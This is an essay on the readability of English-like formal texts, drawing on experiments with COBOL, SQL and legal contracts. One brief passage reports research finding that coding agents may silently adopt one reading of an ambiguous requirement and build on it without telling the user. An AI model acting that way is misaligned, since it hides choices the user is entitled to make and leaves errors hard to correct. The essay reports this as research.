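One line near the beginning of the program sets RATE to 0.90 for the discount. The first invoice is for 1,000. The discount lowers it to 900 and the tax raises it to 1,080, which is correct. The second invoice is also for 1,000, but RATE is now 1.20. The discount step therefore raises the total to 1,200, the tax raises it to 1,440, and the customer pays 360 too much.

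Every paragraph here has a sensible name and does something simple. To find the fault, the reader has to notice that two distant passages share a name and remember that the program runs them more than once. The names make this harder, because a reader who sees APPLY-DISCOUNT in the short passage at the top may well trust the name and not check further. Contracts have the same weakness. If the parties amend the definition of "Business Day" on page 2, they change every deadline that uses the term, including deadlines on pages that nobody reread.

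Researchers who study notations have names for problems like these. Thomas Green proposed a set of "cognitive dimensions" in 1989, and he and Marian Petre applied them at length to visual programming languages in 1996. Green and Blackwell (1998), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Information Artefacts*, extend the approach to anything that stores or displays information, including paper documents. Several of the 13 or so dimensions fit the examples above:

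- A hidden dependency is a link between two parts of a text that the reader can't see from one of them, like the shared RATE.
- Visibility and juxtaposability concern how easily a reader can find two passages and put them side by side.
- Secondary notation is anything that informs human readers but has no formal effect. The indentation in the nested IF and the blank line in the Year 2000 patch are both examples, and the blank line was misleading.
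- Viscosity is resistance to change. Green and Blackwell point out that it is easier to add a paragraph to a novel than a page to a formal document full of numbered paragraphs and cross-references.

None of these dimensions depends on whether a text looks like English. Green and Blackwell also stress that viscosity is a property of the whole system, not just the notation. The same is surely true of distance, since an editor that lists every line where RATE changes makes the invoice program far easier to audit without changing its text. But the dimensions are only a vocabulary for discussion, and Green and Blackwell themselves call their approach vague compared with methods that produce a precise measure. The four activities they distinguish all involve building or changing something, so they don't cover reading a finished text to find its faults.

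### Rules that affect one another

An online shop has two rules. Members get 10% off, and delivery is free on orders of £50 or more. A member orders goods worth £52. If the shop applies the discount first, the order comes to £46.80 and the member pays for delivery. If it checks for free delivery first, delivery is free. Both rules are clear and neither mentions the other, but someone who wants to know the price has to consider them together.

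As a text grows, there are more and more such combinations. With n yes-or-no conditions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might affect each other, and 2ⁿ different cases:

| Conditions | Pairs | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |

If each condition takes one line, a text with 20 conditions is twice as long as one with ten but has 1,024 times as many cases. At one minute per case, a person working nonstop would need about 17 hours for ten conditions and about two years for 20.

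These figures are upper limits. If each of ten conditions controls something separate, such as its own box on a form, the reader can check them one by one and ignore the combinations. The nested IF from the Dutch manual has three conditions and therefore eight cases, but only four routes through it, because the later conditions don't matter once an earlier one has failed. So a long text with independent rules can be easier to follow than a short one in which each rule changes something that the next one tests. The number of cases is the same whether the rules are written in COBOL, in symbols or in a contract, though English wording may keep a reader from noticing how many there are.

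### Dijkstra's argument for symbols

The best-known attack on programming in ordinary language is *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a short note from the late 1970s by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. People had long found it tiresome that computers carried out even obviously mistaken instructions to the letter. Some proposed machines that would take instructions in English or Dutch. They accepted that these machines would be harder to build but were sure they would be easier to use.

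Dijkstra argued that giving the machine more of the work doesn't necessarily leave the person with less, because communication is itself work, and a badly chosen way of communicating can mean more work for both. He considered formal symbols a privilege rather than a burden. A person who manipulates a formal text has only a few simple rules to obey, and those rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He thought people find their native tongue natural because it lets them easily make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

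For example, a speaker may say "five plus three times two" without ever noticing that it could mean 16 or 11, but someone who writes (5 + 3) × 2 has had to choose between them.

The argument is strongest against ordinary English. It applies less easily to COBOL, which looks like English but is a formal language. The Year 2000 patch satisfied all of COBOL's rules, so formal rules alone were not enough to exclude nonsense. The rules also have to be simple enough for people to apply correctly, and a 61-word sentence about ELSE suggests that COBOL's were not.

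#### The history of algebra

Dijkstra supported his case with history, writing that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial. He claimed that algebra in the Islamic world died when it returned to words after a timid attempt at symbols, and that modern civilization became possible only when Europeans such as Viète, Descartes and Leibniz designed proper symbolisms.

He is wrong that a return from symbols to words killed Islamic algebra, because algebraists had never stopped writing in words. In *Algebraic Symbolism in Medieval Arabic Algebra*, Oaks (2012) explains that they wrote their books entirely in words, including the numbers, because their readers recited and memorized texts. They calculated in some kind of notation on a dust board or other erasable surface, then put the results into words for others. A notation specific to algebra appeared in north-west Africa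 in the twelfth century, but al-Khwārizmī, al-Karajī and Omar Khayyam had already written their algebraic works without it. Textbooks taught the new notation for about three centuries, but Oaks stresses elsewhere that it never replaced the verbal form. He also detects no advance that it led to, perhaps partly because education had become rigid.

Oaks supports Dijkstra on a narrower point, that algebra in words was often ambiguous about which terms belonged together. In Abū Kāmil's phrase "the root of twenty māls māl and two māls, whose root is taken", where a māl is the square of the unknown, a reader has to work out how much each "root" covers. In the notation, the root sign extends over everything it applies to. The ambiguity in Abū Kāmil's wording is the same kind that arose about a thousand years later in COBOL, where readers had to work out where a condition ended.

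European symbols also developed differently from the way Dijkstra supposed. Høyrup (2026), in *The several faces and the interlaced roots of the "New Algebra"*, traces most of their features to a slow, uneven accumulation that began in fourteenth-century Italy. The writer of one manuscript from that century added two fractions by the usual rules even though their denominators were phrases, "a thing" and "a thing and 5", written out in full. Dardi of Pisa used a single letter for the unknown in 1344, but only as an abbreviation, and he arranged it so that it couldn't be used in calculation. A text was made formal by the rules for manipulating it, and those rules could apply to words as well as to letters.

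Høyrup also discusses the parenthesis, which marks scope in algebra roughly as END-IF does in COBOL. Viète and Descartes had no general version of it, and it became an ordinary tool of algebra only after the middle of the eighteenth century. Mathematicians evidently made considerable progress without a general way to mark scope, but they needed roundabout methods.

#### Programming in English after all

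Dijkstra also wrongly predicted that natural language programming would fail. He thought anyone with enough technical insight could predict this, and he suspected that machines programmed this way would be as "damned difficult to make as they would be to use". People now describe programs in English and AI models write them. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of public discussion among people who work with these tools, reports that natural language has become a practical way to draft, explain, restructure and test code.

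He also guessed that if people had only ever had their native tongue for instructing computers, computer science would consist mainly of struggling towards a well-defined formal system, and success might take a few thousand years. AI models can now turn an English request into a formal program in minutes, but they learned to do this partly from the vast amount of code people had already written in formal languages, so their success doesn't test his guess. The formal text also remains, because the computer runs the code rather than the request.

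The other half of his forecast, that such machines would be hard to use, has held up better. Under a requirement from earlier, the system shall reorder an item when its stock falls to or below its order point. This doesn't specify whether the system should order once or three times if the stock stays low for three days while a delivery is on its way. *CONTRA* (2026) describes how a coding agent, an AI model that writes and changes software, may silently adopt one plausible reading of a requirement like this and carry on. Later code then relies on that choice, which makes it increasingly hard to correct.

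Researchers are working on ways to expose such choices. One earlier method, ClarifyGPT, has a model write several programs from the same request and checks whether they behave differently. If one program orders once and another orders every night, the request didn't specify how often to order, and the user should decide. The method also asks many unnecessary questions, which *CONTRA* tries to filter out. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests how well nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, clarify incomplete requirements before they build the software. These methods partly answer Dijkstra's objection, since they use formal programs to reveal what the English left unclear.

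Users also have to learn how to phrase their requests. A participant in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) called this "learning to play by [the model's] rules". The study suggests that people may avoid a programming language's syntax but then have to find out which kinds of English produce good results. Moyne said something close to this about query languages in 1977, though a model accepts far more kinds of English than any query language of that time.

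### Three explanations

There are three plausible explanations of why English-like formal texts become hard to follow, and they call for different remedies.

One explanation is that the English wording itself makes these texts hard to read. The examples with NOT, AND and ANY support this, because in each of them a reader goes wrong by trusting the usual meaning of an ordinary word. If this is right, writers of such texts should use fewer familiar words, or at least words that warn the reader not to assume the usual meaning.

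Another explanation is that longer texts are harder to read in any notation because their parts interact in more ways, and that resemblance to English only hides this. A short sample looks easy, so people expect a long text to be easy too. The way cases multiply supports this explanation, as does the fact that C has the same trouble with ELSE. The remedy would be to reduce the number of rules that a reader has to consider together.

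The third is neglect and poor organization. Hicks blamed the failure of COBOL systems in 2020 on years without maintenance, and Shneiderman found that computer scientists had largely ignored the language, so its users lacked tested advice on how to write it well. The shared RATE in the invoice program is also mainly a case of bad organization. On this view, a long text can stay readable if competent people keep it in order.

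These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one feature of a text and measures how accurately people predict outcomes or find faults:

| If the cause is | Put the same rules into symbols | Add interacting rules | Reorganize the text without changing its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| English wording | Trained readers become more accurate | Accuracy falls faster in English than in symbols | Little change |
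| Size and interaction | Little change in accuracy, but readers are less overconfident | Accuracy falls about equally in both | Accuracy improves only if readers can now ignore some combinations |
| Neglect and poor organization | Little change | Accuracy holds up if the text stays in good order | Accuracy improves clearly |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and single cases are unlikely to show which. All three fit the Year 2000 patch. A language modelled on English had no marker for the end of a condition, the fault appeared only when new code was combined with old code, and a crude tool made the change. An experimenter would have to vary the wording, the number of interacting rules and the organization independently to separate the explanations, and also ask readers how sure they were of their answers.

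## Experiments with people reading and writing queries and programs

In most experiments on query languages, participants write a query for a question given in English. Notes on a 1981 survey by Phyllis Reisner, published as *Human Factors Studies of Database Query Languages* (2015), list query writing as the most common task in the field. An auditor instead has to read somebody else's query and work out what it means. Shneiderman (1978) pointed out in *Improving the Human Factors Aspect of Database Interactions* that code that is easy to write may not be easy to understand.

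Writing scores are still useful evidence about reading, because someone who writes AND where the question calls for OR would probably misread AND too. But writing also requires remembering keywords that a reader can see on the page, and writers can avoid constructions they don't understand, while an auditor has to deal with every construction in the text.

### English keywords and terse notation

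SEQUEL had a predecessor called SQUARE, by the same designers. It relied on the position of words and had hardly any keywords. The query for the names of employees in the toy department looks roughly like this, with the column names below the line:

```
    EMP    ('TOY')
NAME   DEPT
```

In 1975 Reisner, Boyce and Chamberlin published a comparison of SQUARE and SEQUEL. They taught the languages to university students, some of whom could program, and then asked the students to translate English questions into queries. Students who couldn't program did better with SEQUEL, while programmers did about equally well with both. SEQUEL's English keywords helped the non-programmers, but they may not explain the whole difference, because the languages also differed in layout.

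Shneiderman reports that Reisner's non-programmers got more than 70% of the simplest kinds of SEQUEL query right, and her programmers more than 80%. These queries compare a column with a value, combine such comparisons with AND, OR and NOT, or take an average. They don't include queries that feed one result into another, sort rows into groups, or involve "all" of something, which Shneiderman thought difficult for most users. Chamberlin and colleagues recall in their 1976 paper on SEQUEL 2 that the tests exposed several features students found hard to learn, and that the designers revised SEQUEL as a result.

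In *An Empirical Investigation into Programming Language Syntax*, Andreas Stefik and Susanna Siebert (2013) asked people to rate how well various words and symbols fitted a programming concept. Non-programmers thought `repeat` a much better word for repetition than `for`, which most languages use. Stefik and Siebert then had beginners write short programs, working from examples, in one of six languages, including Randomo, for which they had chosen many of the symbols at random. Beginners using Python, Ruby or Quorum were significantly more accurate than those using Randomo, but those using Java or Perl were not. Stefik designed Quorum, so he had an interest in its success, though not in that of Python or Ruby.

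Well-chosen words evidently help a beginner get a few lines right. Neither experiment can show whether the advantage lasts when the text is long.

### Asking in English and asking in SQL

Several researchers compared SQL with English itself. Small and Weldon had 20 people type queries at a terminal in English and in a subset of SEQUEL, while assistants in another room played the part of the computer. Each person used both languages, and half started with English. They were no more accurate in English, and they were faster in SEQUEL.

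Shneiderman thought this design too constrained, because participants had to follow the layout of the tables even when they wrote in English. He asked 22 students in a COBOL course to imagine they were choosing which department of a store to work in, and to write questions to a database of the store's employees that would help them decide. Each student did this once in English and once in SEQUEL, after 15 minutes with a four-page booklet on the language. A question was valid if it was relevant and the database could answer it.

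| Average per student | SEQUEL | English |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions | 3.04 | 2.54 |
| Invalid questions | 0.23 | 1.91 |

Only the difference in invalid questions was statistically significant. In English, students asked sensible questions that the database couldn't answer, such as what the managers' personalities were like or how often the store gave raises. Nine of the 11 students who began with English asked at least one invalid question in English, compared with three of the 11 who had used SEQUEL first. Learning the formal language first seems to have taught the second group what the database could answer.

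The booklet came with a short test, one of the few in this period that involved any reading. Students had to work out the results of three SEQUEL queries and translate four English questions. Shneiderman gives the average score as 3.95 out of seven, but the individual scores he prints average 5.0. He used the test only to check that the students had learned something.

Researchers at New York University tested USL, an IBM prototype that translated English questions into SQL. For the laboratory part, reported in *Natural Language for Database Queries* (1983), Vassiliou, Jarke and colleagues recruited 61 students with little or no computing experience. All of them had two hours' training on a database of the business school's alumni and their donations. Then 34 had three and a half hours' training in the restricted English that USL accepted, and 17 had the same amount in SQL. The other ten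 had only a ten-minute introduction to USL. Everyone then answered 15 questions on paper.

The trained English group got 44.6% of the queries essentially correct and the SQL group 53.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. English was quicker to write and took about 21 words a question, compared with 34 in SQL. The ten students without language training got 4.7% correct. They tended to describe a procedure, telling the computer to take numbers from one table and match them with another, which USL couldn't handle. Even trained students wrote stilted sentences to stay within the rules, such as asking where "the alumnus whose first is john and whose last name is eastburn" lives.

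"Essentially correct" was also a generous standard, and an auditor would have to reject some of the queries that met it. It covered misspellings that a good system would catch, wrong values such as "Bston" that would return an empty list, and minor errors that would return a wrong list, if the question or the language partly caused them.

The students also rated how certain they were of their approach to each question. Those ratings correlated with their scores at only 0.33, so a student's certainty was a poor guide to whether a query was right.

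*A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval* (Jarke, Turner and colleagues, 1983) reports a field trial in which eight paid young people answered real questions from the school's administrators over about half a year. Four began with English and four with SQL, and they switched halfway. They submitted 1,081 queries for 87 tasks and solved 44.2% of the SQL tasks but only 17.1% of the English ones. Much of the gap came from the first phase, when they solved only 4.8% of the English tasks, partly because of faults in the prototype. In the second phase they solved 50% of the SQL tasks and 30% of the English ones. One person accounted for more than half of all the successes in English.

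These trials are stronger evidence against USL than against English. USL's users had to learn which sentences the machine would accept, as did users of the English-like query languages that Moyne criticized.

### Harder questions and larger databases

In the field trial, people using SQL solved 58% of the tasks that needed a single query but only 38% of those that needed five or more. For people using English, the success rate fell from 20% to 14%. The researchers had judged beforehand how many queries each task needed, so the drop isn't just due to confused people submitting more attempts.

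How a language divides up a hard question also matters. Welty and Stemple (1981), in *Human Factors Comparison of a Procedural and a Nonprocedural Query Language*, ran two writing experiments with SQL and a language called TABLET. In SQL the writer describes the rows they want, while in TABLET they set out the steps for getting them. Welty and Stemple made the two languages identical in other respects and taught both mostly from manuals with the same examples. People using TABLET did better on the difficult queries. A series of steps apparently lets a writer deal with one part of a hard question at a time, although SQL's designers had hoped to spare people from thinking about procedure. A reader might benefit from steps in the same way, but Welty and Stemple didn't test this.

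A larger database can make a query harder to write even if the query is the same length. Taipalus (2020), in *The Effects of Database Complexity on SQL Query Formulation*, gave 744 students 15 exercises each during an introductory course. Students in different years worked on a small, medium or larger database, but matching exercises needed the same number of tables and the same SQL features. Students could try as often as they liked and see the correct result while they worked.

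Taipalus counted exercises that a student never attempted as failures. His counts of submitted queries make it possible to separate the two:

| Tables in the database | Exercises attempted | Correct, of all exercises | Correct, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 62.4% | 74% |
| 7 | 82% | 55.0% | 67% |
| 11 | 70% | 47.4% | 68% |

The overall success rate falls steadily as the number of tables grows, and Taipalus suggests that irrelevant tables strain a writer's working memory. But among students who attempted an exercise, those with 11 tables did about as well as those with seven, so the drop in the overall rate between those two sizes comes from students not attempting the exercises. They may have found the larger database daunting, but the exercises were voluntary and the databases also covered different subjects (social media, rally timing and film rental). The overall success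 rates are therefore weaker evidence that size itself causes errors than they first appear.

Learners also make queries longer than they need to be. In *So many brackets!*, Miedema, Fletcher and Aivaloglou (2022) analysed about 8,000 student attempts at six exercises. Students added unnecessary elements, used too many brackets and too much nesting, and kept building on queries that already contained mistakes. Anyone checking such a query has to work out which parts matter, so some of the difficulty of reading a long query may come from how it was written rather than from the question it answers.

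Wrong queries often run without an error message. According to *Learning SQL from within* (2024), an earlier large study by Ahadi and colleagues found syntax errors in 54% of student attempts. Another 40% were valid SQL but returned a wrong result for at least one possible set of data, and only 6% were correct. These figures count attempts rather than students, so a student who fails nine times before succeeding adds nine failures. Repeated attempts don't always lead to a correct query. In *SQLRepair* (2021), 42 students made 350 attempts at a problem that required combining two tables, and only one student solved it.

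### Marking where a condition ends

In experiments published in 1973 and 1977, Max Sime, Thomas Green and David Guest studied the problem that END-IF was later meant to solve in COBOL. People who had never programmed wrote instructions for a simple machine, such as how to cook food depending on whether it was hard or leafy. In the first experiment, nested conditions were easier for them than jumps to labels.

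The second experiment compared ways of marking scope. One version enclosed each branch in BEGIN and END, as several programming languages did. Another repeated the condition at every turn:

```
IF leafy: boil
NOT leafy: fry
END leafy
```

The repetition makes the text longer, but beginners made fewer errors with it and corrected the remaining ones more easily. In a nested version, a reader who reaches NOT leafy doesn't have to search upwards for the IF it belongs to.

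Green (1977) followed these writing tasks with a reading task, in which professional programmers answered questions about finished programs. For some questions they were given the conditions and had to work out what the machine would do. For others they were given an action and had to work out what conditions would lead to it. The repeated conditions helped mainly with the second kind, which is also the kind an auditor has to answer after finding a suspicious payment. Even professionals read the same rules more easily when the text marked their scope clearly, although the programs were tiny compared with a payroll system.

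### Reading a nested query

Leventidis, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *QueryVis*, observe that reading SQL has had much less attention than writing it. They illustrate the difficulty with a table called Likes, which has a row for each drinker and beer that the drinker likes. The task is to find drinkers who like a unique set of beers. With their labels for the table changed, the query is:

```
SELECT a.drinker FROM Likes a
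WHERE NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT * FROM Likes b
    WHERE b.drinker <> a.drinker
    AND NOT EXISTS (
        SELECT * FROM Likes c
        WHERE c.drinker = b.drinker
        AND NOT EXISTS (
            SELECT * FROM Likes d
            WHERE d.drinker = a.drinker
            AND d.beer = c.beer))
    AND NOT EXISTS (
        SELECT * FROM Likes e
        WHERE e.drinker = a.drinker
        AND NOT EXISTS (
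            SELECT * FROM Likes f
            WHERE f.drinker = b.drinker
            AND f.beer = e.beer)))
```

Suppose Ann likes ale and stout, and Cat likes only ale. Each likes a unique set of beers, so the query should return both. To check Ann, the database tries Cat as the other drinker, `b`. The block that begins with `c` looks for a beer that Cat likes and Ann doesn't. There is none, so the first inner condition is true. The block that begins with `e` looks for a beer that Ann likes and Cat doesn't, and finds stout, so the second inner condition is false. Cat therefore doesn't match Ann, and the query returns Ann. It also returns Cat, because Ann likes a beer that Cat doesn't.

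If someone deletes the `e` block and closes the remaining brackets, the query still runs, but it now drops Ann because every beer that Cat likes is also on Ann's list. Each remaining line is as clear as before, and the query still gives the right answer on any table where no drinker's list contains all of another's.

SQL has no "for all", so "Ann likes every beer that Cat likes" has to be written as "there is no beer that Cat likes and Ann doesn't". Leventidis and colleagues draw the query as a diagram instead, with linked boxes for the tables and a special border for "for all".

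They tested their diagrams on 42 people recruited through an online marketplace, all of whom had passed a short SQL exam. After a tutorial of two or three minutes, each participant read nine queries about a music database and chose the right interpretation of each from four similar sentences. One query was for artists who have no album with a track composed by someone with the same name as the artist. The wrong answers put the "not" in a different place, as in artists who have an album without any such track. Each person saw three queries in SQL, three as diagrams and three in both forms.

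| Form | Typical time per question | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| SQL | 80 seconds | 36% |
| Diagram | 64 seconds | 29% |
| Both | 79 seconds | 30% |

The gain in speed from the diagram alone is convincing, but the reduction in errors could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Showing both forms saved almost no time. The researchers had planned for 84 participants and excluded another 38 who had rushed or apparently cheated.

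These people misread 36% of the queries even though they knew some SQL, earned a bonus for correct answers, and had the right interpretation in front of them. The nine questions ranged from simple combinations of tables to nested queries, so the average doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from nesting.

### Checking SQL that a model wrote

When an AI model writes the query, the user's main task is to read it. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) reports an experiment with 20 people who knew SQL. Some wrote their own queries, and the others asked a language model for them. Those using the model were faster by about 212 seconds per query, or 31% on the scale used in the analysis. Their success rate was 18 percentage points lower, though with so few participants this could be chance.

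The study contrasts this with an experiment by Ning and colleagues, in which participants had to repair SQL that a model had written. Special repair tools gave no significant overall gain in speed or accuracy over editing the query directly. Together, the two experiments suggest that models save people time writing queries but don't make it easier to tell whether a query is right. The study also suggests why the earlier New York laboratory trial found a smaller gap in accuracy between English and SQL. The trial's participants wrote on paper, so no system showed them a plausible wrong answer to accept.

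*How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs* (2026) studied 16 people as they looked for faults in complex generated queries, with and without help from a language model. Half of them had used SQL for less than a year, and four had used it for more than six. Without a model, a person can trace the query clause by clause or run it, but either method can miss a fault. Running the shortened drinkers query on a convenient table would show nothing wrong, and tracing it would turn up no faulty line, because the fault is a missing line. A checker would need to run the query on a case like Ann and Cat, and they would already need a fair idea of what might be wrong to think of such a case.

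Many people who receive model-written queries can't trace them. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes a study by Gu and colleagues of 22 analysts who checked AI-generated data analyses. Those who were comfortable with code read the code, while others preferred plain-language explanations or went back to the original data. Going back to the data is a real check, but relying on an explanation is riskier. The same paper cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

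### Wording, size or organization

The experiments are fairly good evidence that English wording in general is not the main cause of the difficulty. If it were, trained people should do better with symbols, but Reisner's programmers did no better with the symbolic SQUARE than with the English-like SEQUEL, and her non-programmers did worse with SQUARE. Beginners in Stefik and Siebert's experiment also benefited from familiar words. However, none of these experiments measured how often particular words such as AND or ANY mislead people.

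The evidence that organization helps is stronger. Writers did better on hard queries when they could work in steps, and both beginners and professionals benefited from clear markers of scope. Diagrams made queries quicker to read without changing their meaning. Each experiment changed the form but kept the task the same, so having fewer rules to consider can't explain the improvement.

Failure is also clearly more common in larger tasks, but the experiments isolate the effect of size less well. Harder tasks in the New York field trial needed more queries, more tables and more thought at once, and Taipalus's students often gave up before writing anything. Nobody in these studies added interacting rules one at a time to an English-like text and to an equivalent text in symbols. The results therefore suggest that size and organization matter more than wording, but they don't establish how much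 each contributes.

These results also come from a narrow range of readers and texts. Most participants were students, usually with a few minutes or hours of training, and most of the queries would fit on a page. Professionals who use a language every day would probably do better on texts of this length, but at work they have to read much longer ones. Someone who misreads a third of short queries can't safely audit a report built from 20 of them. An experienced programmer with a much lower error rate could still miss a fault that arises only when two distant parts of a program interact.

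## Contracts and statutes: experiments with readers and records of growth

Researchers have tested legal texts on practising lawyers as well as laypeople, whereas most participants in the query-language experiments were students. The legal tests used short passages, but other researchers have counted the words, sections and cross-references in whole bodies of law over many years. Together, the tests and counts help to separate the difficulty of reading a badly built sentence from the difficulty of combining many rules.

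### Taking one sentence apart

Contracts often define a term in the middle of the sentence that first uses it. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, give an example about severance pay. A shortened version would be:

> If any payment to the Executive (all such payments, including bonuses under Section 3, being the "Total Payments") would attract excise tax, the Company shall reduce the severance pay.

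This is center-embedding, with a 12-word definition between "any payment to the Executive" and the rest of the condition. An editor can move the definition into a sentence of its own:

> If any payment to the Executive would attract excise tax, the Company shall reduce the severance pay. All such payments, including bonuses under Section 3, are the "Total Payments".

This is much easier to read, but its meaning may have changed. In the original, "such payments" can only mean payments to the Executive, because the tax hasn't come up yet. In the new version the phrase follows a sentence about taxed payments, so it might mean only those. Suppose the Executive is due $600,000, of which $400,000 would attract the tax, and another clause caps the Total Payments at $500,000. If the Total Payments include everything, the cap costs the Executive $100,000. If they include only the taxed payments, it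 costs nothing. A safer second sentence would be:

> "Total Payments" means all payments to the Executive, taxed or not, including bonuses under Section 3.

Two published rewrites of the real clause differ on this point. The study's version, which MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reproduces, repeats whose payments it means, while the one in *Readable Contracts, part 2*, a University of Texas article for lawyers, keeps "such". A court would probably work out the intended meaning from the rest of the contract. The Dutch programming manual made worse mistakes when it simplified a nested COBOL condition, but in both cases someone needs to check the simplified text against the original.

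### What simpler sentences did for readers

Martínez and colleagues first compared contracts with nine other kinds of English, about 10 million words in all. Dinerstein reports in *Understanding Lawyers* that center-embedding and jargon were each about two and a half times as common in the contracts, and the passive voice four times as common. These counts can't show which features make a text harder to read, so the researchers ran two experiments with 184 people in total. Participants read short passages on typical contract topics such as liability and warranties. Half of each person's passages were in legalese, and the other half were versions with the same content but without the difficult features.

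People remembered and understood less of the legalese. Center-embedding hurt recall the most. Rare words also hurt, and readers did better with "tenant" and "landlord" than with "lessee" and "lessor". The passive voice and unusual capitals made no measurable difference, although both are typical of contracts. Changing hundreds of passive sentences in a contract to active ones may therefore not help readers much, especially if definitions still interrupt other sentences.

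An earlier report by the same group, *What did I sign?*, looked at whether experienced readers cope better with legalese. The researchers estimated reading experience by asking people to pick real authors out of a list of names. People with more experience understood more of the passages but didn't remember more, and legalese hindered them about as much as it did everyone else.

Masson and Waldron (1994), in *Comprehension of legal contracts by non-experts*, had tried a more gradual approach. They redrafted a set of standard contracts in three stages:

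1. They removed or replaced archaic and redundant terms.
2. They simplified the words and the sentence structure.
3. They defined legal terms or replaced them with simpler ones.

Laypeople then paraphrased the contracts and answered questions about them. Simpler words and sentences reliably improved their answers, but comprehension was still very low. Masson and Waldron concluded from the wrong answers that people also had trouble with the legal ideas themselves, some of which conflicted with what they already believed. For example, a lease might state in plain English that each of two flatmates is responsible for the whole rent. A tenant who is sure that each of them owes half may understand every word and still give the wrong answer when asked what happens if the other flatmate moves out.

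The title of the 2022 paper attributes the difficulty to poor writing rather than specialized concepts, which is too strong if Masson and Waldron are right. Both studies found that rewriting helps, but they differ on the difficulty that remains. The newer study is less suited to settling that question because its recall test measures memory, and people also forget much of what they read in plain prose. To find out how much of the remaining difficulty comes from legal concepts, a researcher could test the same people on equally long and plain passages about cooking or bus timetables.

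### Lawyers reading legalese

In 2023 the same three researchers gave the comprehension task to lawyers, 105 of them according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* gives the share of each passage that people could recall:

| Readers | Legalese | Simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | about 38% | 45–50% |
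| Lawyers | about 45% | over 50% |

Lawyers remembered about as much of a short passage in legalese as laypeople did of the simplified version. Lawyers also did worse when the wording was convoluted, so sentence structure still matters to trained readers. Green similarly found that even professional programmers read small programs more easily when the text marked the scope of its conditions.

Another group of more than 100 lawyers rated the two kinds of passage. They thought the simplified ones were better written, just as enforceable, and more likely to win a client's agreement. They were also more willing to hire whoever had written them.

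In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, Ken Adams, who writes manuals on contract drafting, objected to the test materials. The legalese passage he examined contained "scienter", "inter se" and "hereinbefore". Adams searched the contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days and found these terms in only 13, 21 and 201 of them respectively, while more than 9,000 contained "hereunder". He considered the supposedly plain passage ordinary legalese. If the other passages were similar, the experiment compared exaggerated legalese with the normal kind, and its figures don't show how much lawyers would gain from a rewrite of the contracts they handle. The gain could be smaller, because real contracts contain fewer oddities, or larger, because a good drafter would go well beyond the researchers' plain version.

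Adams also pointed out that the passage contained none of the stock phrases that lead to lawsuits, such as "indemnify and hold harmless". Such phrases were hard to include because the researchers needed two versions with the same meaning, and lawyers disagree about what the phrases mean. As a result, the findings apply only to passages whose meaning is settled, and an auditor's worst problems may well be in other passages.

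### Why people write this way

If lawyers prefer plain versions, it is odd that they keep writing complex ones. In 2023, Gibson guessed that they reuse old contracts and squeeze each new restriction into an existing sentence. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, tested this on people with no need to reuse anything. In one experiment, 200 Americans each wrote eight short texts about crimes such as arson, bribery and drunk driving. Half the texts were laws prohibiting the crime and half were stories about somebody committing it. The writers had all the details from the start for some texts, but for others they wrote a draft from a few details and revised it when they received more.

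Revising had no significant effect, but the kind of text had a very large one. In a second experiment, 80 people wrote either a law or, as if they were tour guides, a description of the law to warn foreign visitors.

| Experiment | Sentences with center-embedding in laws | In the other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and stories | 48.1% | 5.8% |
| Laws and descriptions of laws | 54.6% | 25.7% |

Martínez and colleagues compare laws to magic spells. On their account, people use strange sentences to signal that a text changes the world rather than just describing it. Adams Drafting's *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is* offers a simpler explanation, that people were imitating the turgid legal prose they had seen all their lives. The results fit both explanations. They are also weaker evidence against Gibson's earlier guess than they look, because revising your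 own draft once, a few minutes after writing it, is not much like working on a contract that strangers have been amending for 20 years.

The tour guides had to explain the same conditions and punishments as the lawmakers, but they used center-embedding in fewer than half as many sentences. Much of the convoluted structure in the laws was therefore unnecessary for stating the rules. The guides' rate was still over four times that of the storytellers, so stating exact conditions may itself lead writers to embed some clauses, though this comparison is rough because different people took part.

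*So much for plain language* analysed every law that the US Congress passed from 1951 to 2009, alongside four other kinds of English, in a corpus of some 225 million words. The features that make text hard to process had not become meaningfully rarer in the laws since the government began promoting plain language in the 1970s, and a few had become more common. Martínez (2024), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*, finds the same in laws up to 2022.

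China may be an exception. Blanding's *Why Do Lawyers Write This Way* describes how the cognitive scientist Sihan Chen measured the distance between related words in Chinese sentences. The seventh-century Tang Code was substantially more complex than ordinary prose of its time. Mainland China rebuilt its legal system after 1949 and consulted linguists on the drafting, and the sentences in its laws are now only modestly more complex than those in Wikipedia. Chen's results suggest that convoluted sentences in laws are a choice, though the measure doesn't capture how many rules a citizen has to combine.

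### How much law there is

*A Mathematical Approach to the Study of the United States Code* (2010) reports that the United States Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, has over 22 million words. At 300 words a minute, a person working 40 hours a week would need about 30 weeks to read it once. Nobody needs to read it all, and for a reader with one question, the number of parts that bear on the answer matters more than the total length.

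Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, treated the statutes of the United States and Germany as networks of sections or paragraphs linked by cross-references. The word count of federal law grew by more than half in both countries between 1994 and 2018. The number of chapters in the US Code rose from 2,000 to 2,723. The researchers traced most of the growth to the expansion of the welfare state and the taxes that pay for it.

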